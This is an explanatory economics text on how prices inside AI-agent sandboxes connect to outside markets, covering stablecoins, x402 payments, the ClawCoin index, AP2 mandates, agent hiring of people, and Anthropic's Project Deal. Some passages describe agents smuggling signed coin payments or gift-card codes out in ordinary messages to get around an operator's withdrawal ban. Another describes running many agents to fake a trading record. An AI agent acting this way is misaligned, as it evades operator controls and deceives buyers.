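A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including a secret password. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so the buyer needs to trust the small checking program but not the author.

The buyer still has to check exactly what the seller has proved. Suppose a seller proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The seller must also prove that the result contains exactly the same items as the original list. For a large program such as a web browser, stating everything the buyer wants may be harder than writing the code. The proof also assumes that the chip and the other software work as described.

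A proof of a purely mathematical statement comes closest to being verifiable by any buyer, because the statement can capture everything the buyer wants. A buyer could post a statement and lock up $10,000 for the first valid proof. A program would check each submission and pay the winner, so agents that knew nothing about each other could trade safely. Sellers could first submit a hash of their proof and reveal the proof later, to stop a rival from copying it on its way to the checker and claiming the prize. The earliest hash that matches a valid proof would win.

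The seller will probably be paid only once, because anyone can copy the proof after it becomes public, and a copy from a stranger is as good as the original. Better verification lets honest resellers of inference credits charge more, but it can make the price of an item that anyone can copy fall faster, because buyers no longer need to pay the original seller for reassurance. For example, when a data publisher posts a hash of its file so that customers can detect tampering, buyers of pirated copies can also use the hash to check that their copies match the original.

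### A public dataset, a trading signal and an open-source library

Anyone can download US census tables for free, so agents with internet access shouldn't pay for them. In a sandbox that inspects everything brought in, someone has to pay for the inspection. If it costs $500, the first agent to import the tables might recover that from a few eager buyers before copies bring the price close to zero. The early price inside the sandbox would reflect the cost of inspection. An agent could keep charging for a cleaned or regularly updated version, but buyers would then be paying for its work on the data.

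A secret trading signal is a file that many funds can use at once, but they compete for the same profits. Suppose it predicts which shares will rise tomorrow, and buying them today earns $10,000 before the price catches up. If two funds have the signal, they probably earn less than $5,000 each. The holder may be better off never selling it, and a buyer would want proof that the seller had stopped using it.

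The buyer also has to check that the signal works. A seller can publish a hash of each day's prediction in advance and reveal the prediction afterwards, which proves the record is genuine without exposing the method. But in a sandbox where new agents cost almost nothing, a dishonest seller could run 1,024 agents that between them make every possible sequence of ten up-or-down predictions. One agent will be right ten times in a row, and the seller can then sell that agent's "signal".

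Even if nobody sells the signal, it can link prices inside the sandbox to prices outside it. An agent that has the signal will buy the shares, or a coin that follows them, wherever they are cheapest. Other traders see the price move and can infer part of what the agent knew, though the file itself may stay secret inside the sandbox.

An open-source library is free both inside and outside the sandbox, so its two prices match without any arbitrage. Agents pay for scarcer things, such as maintenance, security reviews and computers to run the library on. Some companies also sell a separate licence to customers who don't want to follow the open-source terms, which can include sharing their own changes. If researchers disclosed another bug as serious as Heartbleed, agents inside and companies outside would all want repairs within hours. The price of expert review could jump in both places while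 the library remained free.

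## Cryptocurrencies and stablecoins

Unlike someone who sells a dataset, someone who pays with a coin doesn't keep a copy. Because coins are digital, blockchains use a shared ledger to stop owners from spending the same one twice. Each coin's ledger covers all its wallets worldwide, so coins can cross a sandbox boundary more easily than credits or computing time.

### How a coin moves

A wallet consists of two linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign payments, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. To make a payment, the owner signs a message giving the amount and the recipient's address, then sends it to a computer on the network. The network's computers check the signature and the balance, agree on the order of payments and add them to the ledger, usually for a small fee.

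Anyone can repeat these checks, so an agent can confirm that it has received a payment without trusting the payer or a bank. The network works the same way whether a person or a program holds the key, and wherever they are. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that anyone who generates a pair of keys can start trading at once, without approval from a government or company. An agent in a sandbox can therefore use the same coin as a trader outside, unless the operator stops it from reaching the network.

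Blocking an agent's access to the blockchain may not keep its coins inside the sandbox. A signed payment is a short piece of text, and anyone who receives it can submit it, so the agent could hide one in a report to someone outside. To stop coins from leaving, an operator would have to hold the private keys itself and sign only the payments it approves. Agents would then have balances on the operator's books, which are closer to a sandbox currency than to coins.

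### Dollar coins, volatile coins and coins for agents

Stablecoin issuers, such as Circle with USDC and Tether with USDT, hold reserves and promise to redeem each coin for a dollar. Bitcoin has no issuer and no redemption price, so its value can change by several percent in a day. New bitcoins come from mining, which an agent with spare computing time could in principle do.

Some projects issue coins for agents to use. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes Agentverse, a platform with over 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. Agents there can charge each other in FET (the platform's own coin), in USDC, or in ordinary money through the payment company Stripe. FET also trades on public exchanges, so it does little to insulate agents from outside prices. If its dollar price halves, an agent that charged 10 FET for a $2 job will soon charge 20.

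The choice of coin also affects arbitrage. In the earlier round trip, a trader needed two shared assets because the sandbox's currency could not leave. If agents pay each other in USDC, then USDC is one shared asset, and the trader needs only one more. A trader who buys an inference credit for $0.60 outside and sells it for 0.80 USDC inside can spend the profit inside or outside the sandbox. The operator also loses its influence over the general price level, because it can't issue USDC.

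### An x402 payment from request to settlement

Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather forecast. Under x402, the server replies with the web's "Payment Required" code and its payment terms, including the price and the address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and resends the request with the authorisation attached. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, so the agent needs only the coins it is spending, which are nearly always USDC.

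These payments are too small for cards. Xu puts the minimum card fee at 30 cents plus a percentage. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes the average x402 payment as a fraction of a cent, but its figures of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions give an average of about 14 cents, which is still less than the card fee.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of USDC. Researchers therefore identify x402 payments partly by checking whether a known facilitator submitted them.

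### How much of this is real trade

TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* counts 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million. Most of them may not be purchases. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined all 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the busiest of these blockchains, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where payers got their money and where recipients sent it, then grouped wallets that appeared to be linked.

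| What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paying itself, or money circulating in a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| A payment within a group of linked wallets | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| A payment to someone outside any group they found | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In one group, a funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets small starting balances. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. Such activity is cheap because facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce the entire count on Base for about $356,000.

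Payments within a linked group may be genuine, because a company that looks after wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine trade of $187,861 to $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure counts only payments to services listed in x402's main catalogue from payers with no visible link to them. Forkast cites a tracker's estimate of $28,000 to $40,000 a day in real volume, which is within that range. Even the upper limit of $72,000 is less than the $100,000 of inference a day that one credit broker offered Lenhard.

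x402 also has few serious buyers and sellers. Visa and the data company Artemis jointly attributed about 90% of its adjusted spending to roughly 4,000 wallets, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total.

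Trade this small is very unlikely to move outside prices. It is also poor evidence of what agents will pay, because someone who trades between their own wallets can choose any price. An index built from x402 payments would need to exclude these trades, but the ledger doesn't show who controls each wallet.

Exchanges are nevertheless building for a much larger market. In June 2026 OKX launched a marketplace where agents can hire each other, hold wallets and pay in stablecoins, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Coinbase, the exchange behind x402, launched Coinbase for Agents the same month. OKX has a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts, and its marketing chief thinks agentic commerce could be worth a trillion dollars within five years. That is about 38,000 times the annual rate implied by the highest estimate of genuine x402 trade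 on Base.

### Where coins meet bank money

Moving a coin's value into a bank account is usually the hardest transfer. Someone has to sell the coin through an exchange or redeem it with the issuer, and these companies generally check their customers' identities. Banks also ask for documents such as passports. Xu calls this requirement an insurmountable barrier for agents because agents have no legal status.

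Identity checks are less of a barrier for an agent with a willing owner, who can pass them once and cash out for 10,000 agents. An agent without a willing owner might have to sell its USDC to a person with a bank account for, say, 97 cents a coin. The checks can therefore make the same coin worth less to some holders than to others. They also leave a record that could help the authorities trace an owner.

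Problems at this boundary helped cause the Korean bitcoin premium, and they can affect stablecoins too. In March 2023, USDC fell below 90 cents over a weekend after part of its reserves became stuck in a failed bank. Its price recovered once people again expected to be able to redeem it in full.

Identity checks have much less effect on arbitrage between two items that sell for coins. A trader who converts dollars to USDC, makes 100 round trips through a sandbox and then converts back pays the bank-related costs only once. If those costs total 3%, they add about 0.03% to the cost of each trip.

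Issuers can also freeze a coin so that it cannot be moved. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the two issuers froze over $2 billion of stablecoins within hours after hackers attacked the exchange Binance in October 2026, and that some of the wallets did not belong to the hackers. An agent can check a coin's history on the ledger before accepting it, but a theft may not be discovered until later. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, so agents have to choose between a stable price and freedom from an issuer.

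### ClawCoin, a coin that follows the price of inference

A balance in dollars doesn't show how much work an agent can afford, because inference prices change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, proposed a coin whose dollar value rises and falls with those prices. They start from a simple account of an agent's treasury:

T(t + 1) = T(t) + R(t) − K(t),

where T(t) is the balance at time t, R(t) is the agent's revenue and K(t) is its operating cost. The equation holds in any currency. What the currency changes is the agent's execution capacity, which is the amount of standard computing work its balance can pay for.

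In an invented example, a standard job costs 10 cents, so $1,000 buys 10,000 jobs. The table shows what happens when the price of a job changes, depending on whether the agent holds the $1,000 in USDC or ClawCoin.

| New price of a job | USDC: value | USDC: jobs | ClawCoin: value | ClawCoin: jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cents | $1,000 | 8,000 | $1,250 | 10,000 |
| 7 cents | $1,000 | 14,286 | $700 | 10,000 |

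ClawCoin protects an agent against rises in inference prices, but the agent gives up the benefit of falls. Xing assumed in a simulation of token futures that inference prices fall about 30% a year. If they keep falling at that rate, most agents would do better holding dollars. An agent that has promised a fixed amount of work for a fixed fee might still prefer the certainty of ClawCoin.

The coin's value comes from a reserve of USDC. Anyone can deposit USDC in return for new coins, or hand coins back for USDC, at a price equal to the current index divided by its starting value. If the index has risen 25%, a $100 deposit buys 80 coins.

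### How the index works and how someone could attack it

The index uses the prices that providers post for reading and writing tokens. For each model, a program works out what a standard mix of jobs would cost from each provider and takes the median. It then averages across models, using fixed weights, and smooths the result:

new index = λ × old index + (1 − λ) × latest average,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A cap limits how far the index can move in each period. An oracle, which is a service that brings outside information onto a blockchain, publishes the result. Several members of a committee have to sign it, or else independent reporters submit their own figures and the median counts. The coin's program rejects figures that are unsigned, out of date or too far from the last one.

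Using the median limits how far one dishonest provider can move the index. When one of five providers in a test overstated its price for reading tokens by 50%, an index using averages rose 11.8%, but one using medians rose only 1.9%. The cap reduced the rise further, to 1% per period. This protection requires an honest majority of providers for each model. A closed model may be available from only a few companies, at prices its developer sets, so the median would follow those prices. A developer that held many ClawCoins could raise its own prices and profit from the higher index.

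Smoothing creates a different weakness by making the index predictable. Suppose λ is 0.8 and providers raise their prices by 10%. The index is 2% above its old level after one period, 3.6% after two, 4.9% after three, and eventually 10%. Anyone who saw the providers' new prices could buy coins from the reserve at the old price and redeem them later for up to 10% more. Li and colleagues limit how many coins people can create or redeem in each period, but they accept that some such profit is unavoidable and call it "a bounded tax".

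These profits come out of the reserve, which also shrinks relative to what it owes whenever the index rises. Li and colleagues measure this as

coverage = reserve / (number of coins × price per coin).

With $1.2 million in reserve and a million coins at $1 each, coverage is 1.2. If the index rose by 1% in every period and nobody added money, coverage would fall below 1 after 19 periods. New buyers can't fix this, because each deposit adds as much to the debts as to the reserve. A sponsor has to supply the extra money, or the reserve has to earn enough interest. The token futures that Xing proposed could help, because they would gain value when inference became more expensive.

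### What the tests showed

Li and colleagues first ran simulations in which inference prices suddenly changed. The execution capacity of a fixed treasury fell by as much as 24.7% when held in dollars but only 1.9% when held in ClawCoin. They acknowledge that this was nearly guaranteed, because the coin's value follows the same prices that determine the cost of work. They also report a fall of just 6.8% for agents that kept dollars but tracked inference prices privately. It is hard to see why, since knowing the price of inference doesn't make a fixed sum of dollars buy more of it.

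In other simulations, agents hired each other in chains. In eight-step chains, 17.6% of jobs failed when agents used dollars and 3.2% failed when they used ClawCoin. Li and colleagues then tested agents built on a real language model, GLM-4.7 Flash, in roles such as planner, coder and verifier. These agents succeeded in 81.5% of jobs with ordinary USDC payments and 92.7% with ClawCoin.

These comparisons don't show that the index caused the improvement. The ClawCoin system could also bundle payments so that all or none went through, and it held each job's budget in escrow. The USDC system lacked these features, but a program on the same blockchain could provide them for USDC. A fairer test would include both features in each system and change only the unit. In a separate market of eight agents, only two more avoided bankruptcy with ClawCoin (six) than with USDC (four).

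The reserve tests are useful mainly for showing what happens under stress. When many holders redeemed coins after a mild price rise, they all received their money within five periods. When the index kept rising and little new money came in, only 61% of redemptions went through in that time, and the system paused.

### What such an index would do to the price link

ClawCoin would tie a sandbox's money to an outside price on purpose, much as units redeemable for inference would. If official inference prices rose 25%, a coin worth $1 would become worth $1.25. Inference would still cost the same number of coins, but a $125 hotel room would cost 100 coins instead of 125.

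Unlike the price of resold credits, the coin's price would have both a ceiling and a floor, because the reserve creates and redeems coins at the same price. The limits on volume weaken both. The market price can rise above the reserve's price if too many people want new coins, and fall below it if redemptions have to wait. The link would therefore loosen when prices changed quickly. An operator worried about sudden crashes might see this as an advantage, but agents might have to wait for their money.

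The index also follows official prices, which many agents may not pay. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses private discounts, and relays are a more extreme case. ClawCoin is meant to preserve how much work an agent can afford, but its value would not change if the cost of usable inference through a relay doubled from 25 to 50 cents while official prices stayed the same. An agent that held the coin and relied on the relay could then afford only half as much work.

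Agents inside the sandbox would have little influence on the index. A surge in their demand for inference would raise the index only if providers increased their posted prices in response.

### Payment without proof of delivery

A blockchain can show that an agent paid 14 cents for a weather forecast, but not that the forecast arrived or was any good. If the server waits for payment, it can keep the money and send nothing. If it sends the forecast first, the agent may move its coins elsewhere before the payment goes through. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) sets out several properties that x402 services need to be secure, such as making each authorisation work only once and only for its intended request. These properties prevent some kinds of free-riding, but they don't guarantee the quality of what the buyer receives.

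A cheated buyer also cannot ask the network to reverse the payment, whereas a card company might reverse it. This matters little for one 14-cent purchase, because the agent can stop using the seller, but more if the agent makes thousands of purchases before anyone checks the results.

Xu suggests that a program on the blockchain could hold the buyer's coins until the seller submits a proof that the work is complete. This method suits work such as a mathematical proof but not a market forecast, and proving that a person did a job in the physical world is harder still. ClawCoin's escrow pays out when the agent that did the work signs a receipt. The receipt shows only that the agent claims to have finished, and the agent has an incentive to claim this because signing releases the payment.

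### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Coins are safe only while nobody can work out a private key from a public one. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement published three days later (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the problem lay in the underlying mathematics but was not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

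Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms in which their models found flaws. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies' statement leaves open whether this is affected. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken bitcoin's cryptography.

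Bitcoin fell by almost 14% at one point on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). It reached a low of $40,906.74 on 5 December, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026), down from a record of over $126,000 in October 2025. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) put the week's fall at about 25%. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $4.4 billion of traders' borrowed positions in 24 hours, which made the fall worse.

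虎嗅网's *谁来替你换锁* (2026), published the day before the joint statement, blamed the fall largely on a misunderstanding of papers Anthropic had just released. Those papers were about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, and bitcoin doesn't use lattices. But the joint statement said the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers, so this explanation is no longer very reassuring.

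A way to derive private keys from public ones would make bitcoin less storable, which the price fall alone did not. Thieves could take coins from wallets whose public keys are visible, so how much value survived a year in storage would depend on which wallet held the coin. Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered estimates that privately held wallets of this kind contain about 2 million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total. 虎嗅网 cites a different estimate, of about 6 million exposed coins.

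Agents that pay often would be especially exposed, because making a payment normally reveals the wallet's public key. A bitcoin owner can move the remaining coins to a new address after each payment, but wallets on the blockchains that carry most x402 payments usually keep the same address. An agent's best protection there may be to hold only a few dollars at a time.

Stablecoins rely on similar signatures. Circle can freeze stolen USDC, but it can't replace its users' keys or change the rules of the 37 or so blockchains on which USDC circulates. PYMNTS's *Who Foots the Bill for Fixing Stablecoins in the Quantum Era?* (2026) raises the same problem for institutions that hold stablecoins for customers. Bitcoin has no issuer to organise a change, so its miners, users and the people who run its software would have to agree on one.

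Arbitrage would carry very little risk until an attack began. If a wallet had a 10% chance of losing everything over a year, with the risk spread evenly, a trader who held coins there for ten minutes would face an expected loss of about 0.0002%. A sandbox operator that kept its reserves in the same wallet all year would face an expected loss of 10%.

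## Claims on human-world services

A claim on a human-world service is a right to something that people or firms provide outside the sandbox, such as a haircut, a meal, a hotel room or an hour of somebody's work. Unlike a stablecoin, the service itself can't cross the sandbox boundary, but an agent can trade the right to it. Agents aren't legal persons, so the claim belongs to whoever the agent works for. On hiring platforms that is usually a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

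| Claim | Can an agent pass it on? | When does it lose its value? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift card or voucher | Usually, by sending the code | When it expires or the issuer closes |
| Booking or ticket | Only if the seller allows it | On the date of the stay or event |
| Paid human task | Rarely, because most jobs suit one customer | When the worker's time has passed |
| Permission to spend from a person's account | No | When the task is done or the permission expires |

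### Why an agent can't sell its permission to spend

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses signed documents called mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds.

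AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats these conditions, and the user approves them on a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model. This approval creates "open" mandates. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs the exact order and the agent signs "closed" mandates for it. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order meets the user's conditions, then return signed receipts.

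If agent A tried to sell this permission to agent B, B couldn't use the open mandates without A's private key, because they contain A's public key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the current version doesn't cover passing a mandate to another agent. Even with the private key, B could only buy two tickets to that concert, using money that still belonged to A's user.

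A permission to spend $1,000 limits how much outside money an agent can bring into the sandbox, but it isn't an asset worth $1,000. If 10,000 agents each have one, the sandbox doesn't hold $10 million. But if many owners raised their spending limits at once, more outside money could arrive, and prices inside could rise without any arbitrage.

An agent's purchases can be assets. If an agent buys tickets for $600, it may be able to sell them to another agent for sandbox currency. The merchant has checked the order, but not what the agent does with the tickets afterwards.

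An agent could also, in effect, rent out its permission to spend a user's money, much as a startup sells the use of its inference credits through a relay. If a user lets an agent buy $200 of groceries a week, the agent could order groceries for another household and take payment in units. Designers can add new kinds of conditions to AP2 mandates, and one that fixes the delivery address would prevent this.

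### Gift cards and bookings

A gift card, like a prepaid inference credit, has a ceiling on its resale price but usually no floor. Gift cards are easier to transfer, though, because many shops accept them from anyone who knows the code.

A gift card's resale discount shows how convertible it is into cash. If a $100 card sells for $88 on a resale site that keeps $8, the seller recovers 80% of its face value. The buyer wants $12 off because the card works in only one shop and its code may turn out to have no balance. A supermarket's card should sell for closer to its face value than a spa's, because more people would have spent the money there anyway.

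An agent can get around a ban on withdrawals by hiding a gift card's code in an ordinary message, just as it can hide a signed coin payment. If the operator lets agents buy gift cards with units but charges 30% to convert units into dollars, agents who lose only 20% on the cards will use them instead.

Gift cards store fairly well. In the United States, federal law requires most purchased cards to stay valid for years, though promotional vouchers may expire within weeks. A booking is useful only until a fixed date. A concert ticket can become more valuable as the date approaches if the concert sells out, but it is worthless once the concert is over.

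A refundable hotel booking has a minimum resale price until its refund deadline. If the hotel will refund $100 until two days before the stay, the person who booked it has no reason to sell for less before then. But the refund normally goes back to the original payment card, so an agent that bought the booking second-hand would have to trust the first owner to pass the money on. An airline ticket is even harder to trade because most airlines won't change the passenger's name on it.

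### How many people have agents hired?

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. A customer posts a job, chooses a worker and pays into escrow, which holds the money until the customer approves the proof of completion. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its home page but doesn't say there how many jobs have been completed.

The public listings suggest that the number was small at first. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings visible on 20 February, which offered places for 12,049 workers at a median of $25 each. Customers had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. The paper puts the share of places filled at 0.8%, though it also seems to count 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. A shortage of workers does not explain either low figure,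 since the median listing had 29 applications.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings, of which 531 were already cancelled by 31 May. All but one came from RentAHuman, because one rival site had a single listing and another had none. Another competitor, RentHuman.com, had earned $92 in total by 23 November, according to TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com*. That figure comes from one payment processor and may miss cryptocurrency payments.

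It is also unclear how many of the customers are agents. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare judged to be real tasks, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 had an agent or bot label. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The labels are poor evidence, though. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through the site's connections for software, and none of those 99 had an agent label. People can use these connections too, so the share of agents could be well above or below the labelled share.

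The few jobs with known details don't establish a going rate. Pérez Colomé describes a Hungarian artist who paid $70 for someone to hold a sign in Budapest for two hours, and a customer who paid €9 for a video of someone walking in circles in Porto for ten minutes. Ignoring travel, the pay was $35 and about $60 an hour. Yet a WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour heard from no agents, and earned nothing in two days even after applying for jobs, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Gizmodo en Español's *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (2026) mentions other users who had few offers or trouble getting paid.

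Once a customer has arranged a job, another agent will seldom want to take it over. For example, one agent account on RentAHuman asked someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. That delivery would be worth nothing to an agent whose owner lives in Porto. An agent could still sell human work inside a sandbox by acting as a contractor. It could take an order in units for a photograph of a shopfront, then pay a person outside in dollars to take it. If photographs cost $15 outside and sold for the equivalent of $25 inside, contractors would have a reason to supply more of them.

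### Project Deal, where agents bargained and people delivered

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives better evidence that agents can trade promises that people keep. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking the employees to approve anything. Each employee had $100 to spend and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus their sales and minus their purchases.

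The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned and 19 ping-pong balls that one agent chose as a present for itself. The nearest thing to a service was a free day with a colleague's dog, which two agents arranged and the employees they represented carried out.

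Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't count. In the real market and one copy, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee was equally likely to get Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users in these mixed markets completed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. If these effects can be added together, switching the better model from the buyer to the seller could raise a price by about $5, a quarter of the $20.05 average.

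A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, though the owner and the buyer were the same people. The example is extreme, but it shows how loosely competition constrains the price of a one-off item. There may be no single price inside a sandbox for arbitrage to move towards the outside price.

Owners didn't seem to notice when they did badly, and owners who are content to overpay do nothing to close a price gap. They rated the fairness of deals almost identically whichever model represented them, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred their Haiku results.

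The gift cards also affect what these prices mean. An employee who could only have resold the card at 10% off would have received $58.50 in cash for the $65 bike.

Participants were volunteers who would see each other at work the next day, so they had more reason to bring the goods they had promised than a stranger hired for $25 would.

### Proof that someone did the job

YeckehZaare had people read every RentAHuman listing in the May sample and record what evidence customers asked for. Some of this evidence, such as a photograph, may have been the job itself, and the listings don't show what workers sent.

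| Evidence requested | Share of 779 listings | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% | Everything, if the worker is lying |
| Photograph | 37.1% | Whether it is old, edited or AI-generated |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% | What the person did |
| Video | 26.6% | The same as a photograph, though it is harder to fake |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | What the person did there |
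| Receipt, purchase or account balance | 10.3% | Whether the goods reached the right person |

Asking for several kinds of evidence makes cheating harder, but it also demands more of the worker. Someone who has to show an identity document and film themselves in public gives up privacy as well as two hours of time. The 438 listings with the most demanding requirements combined them in 154 different ways, so two jobs that each pay $25 may ask quite different things of the worker, which makes them hard for a trader to compare. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that customers need ways to authenticate workers' evidence without invasive surveillance.

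Escrow prevents a customer from leaving with the money, but someone still has to decide whether the work was good. ClawCoin leaves that decision to the worker, while RentAHuman leaves it to the customer, who may be tempted to refuse approval. One researcher on the February study followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent in a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

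AP2's receipts help with a different kind of dispute. If a user denies authorising a $40 grocery order, or the merchant denies accepting it, the receipts can show that they did. They can't show that the groceries arrived. A delivery company could ask the recipient for a one-time code at the door as evidence of delivery. This is better evidence than the courier's own photograph because the recipient has no reason to help the courier cheat, but it doesn't show whether the groceries were damaged.

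### What a voucher loses on its way out

In a hypothetical example, a delivery company sells $50 vouchers that work in one city. An agent buys one inside a sandbox for units and sells it outside on a site that pays in stablecoins. Outside buyers will pay $42 for a second-hand voucher they believe is good. The table shows what the trader would keep on average over many such trades.

| Step | Loss | Value left |
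|---|---|---|
| Second-hand price outside | | $42.00 |
| The resale site takes its commission | 10% | $37.80 |
| The delivery company cancels some resold vouchers | 5% | $35.91 |
| Some vouchers expire before they find a buyer | 2% | $35.19 |
| Some codes turn out to be fake or already spent | 8% | $32.38 |
| The trader pays a fee to turn stablecoins into units | 1% | $32.05 |

The trader makes money only if the voucher costs less than about $32 inside the sandbox, or 320 units if a stablecoin costs 10 units. At 300 units, the expected profit is $2.05. The $8 gap between the voucher's face value and its second-hand price isn't a loss to the trader, because whoever sold it there may have bought it at a discount too.

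The inside price also shouldn't rise much above $50, because anyone can buy a new voucher for that amount and sell it inside. Between roughly $32 and $50, nobody has a reason to trade across the boundary. If the delivery company cancelled the old code and issued a new one whenever a voucher changed hands, nobody could sell a spent code, and the lower limit would rise to about $35.

Even a profitable gap may persist because the market is small. If only 20 people a week in that city want second-hand vouchers, the most a trader can make at 300 units is $41 a week.

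### Do these claims give sandbox currency its value?

A sandbox currency arguably has value because it eventually buys things that agents' owners want, such as meals, hotel rooms and finished work. Tomašev and colleagues' "real-world action budget" depends on this. If 1,000 units of the currency reliably buy a hotel night that costs $100 elsewhere, an owner who needs a room should value each unit at about 10 cents.

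This argument is right about where much of the demand comes from, though a currency that bought only computing time would also have some value.

A more serious objection is that these markets are too thin, local and slow to keep prices inside a sandbox in line with prices outside it. Hiring someone cheaply to hold a sign in Budapest doesn't lower the price of hiring someone to do it in Porto. The price of the voucher in the example can drift by more than a third of its face value before anyone trades on the difference, and agents agreed on $38 for a bike in one deal and $65 for the same bike in another. A currency whose value depended on odd jobs would have a very uncertain exchange rate.

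The best reply is that only one widely used claim has to trade easily. If agents can always buy a large supermarket's $50 gift card for 500 units, a unit is worth about 10 cents to anyone who shops there. A person who wants $70 to hold a sign will then ask for about 700 units, and if the gift card rises to 1,000 units, they will ask for 1,400. Nobody has to buy sign-holding inside the sandbox and resell it outside, because workers can compare the offer with what they could earn or buy elsewhere. People on RentAHuman already seem to think in ordinary money, since 290 of the 303 listings in February quoted dollars or euros.

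The reply works only while the operator sells the gift cards. If sales stopped, workers would have to guess a unit's value from whatever else it bought, and their guesses could differ widely. Workers may also take days to change their prices, so this kind of link is better at keeping average prices in line over months than at passing on a sudden shock.

Shocks can also spread out of a sandbox more easily through small local markets than through deep ones such as bitcoin's. If 200 agents ordered deliveries on the same evening in a town with 40 couriers on duty, people with no connection to the sandbox would pay more to have dinner delivered or wait longer for it.

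## How goods made inside a sandbox link prices when credits cannot leave

People such as couriers and sign-holders sell their work to agents, and agents can also sell work to people. An agent with 40 inference credits that it isn't allowed to transfer can use them to write a program, then sell the program for dollars. The credits can therefore have value outside the sandbox even if they never leave it.

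### The argument and its formula

An extra credit brings its holder more dollars if agents can turn credits into something useful, some of that output can be sold outside the sandbox, and whoever controls the credits keeps the proceeds.

In an invented example, a coding job uses 40 credits and sells outside for $20, and the seller loses 10% to fees and unpaid bills. That leaves $18, or $0.45 per credit. If translation would bring in only $0.36 per credit, the holder should write code instead, and a credit is worth $0.45. In general, a credit is worth the highest value, over all outputs that can leave, of

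price × (1 − share lost in selling) / credits used.

Any other cost of the job, such as paying a person to check it, comes off the revenue before dividing.

What an agent can earn by using a credit sets a minimum resale price, which the credit would otherwise lack. Suppose agents may trade credits with each other but not with outsiders, and a stablecoin that can leave the sandbox costs 10 units of sandbox currency. An agent with coding jobs waiting shouldn't sell a credit for less than 4.5 units, because it can earn the equivalent by using the credit.

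If the provider sells new credits for $1, nobody will buy them to do $20 coding jobs. But someone whose free credits expire next week gains from any job that brings in more than it costs to sell. If the price of a job rose to $50, each credit spent on one would bring in $1.125, and agents would buy credits and use them for jobs until the price fell to about $44.

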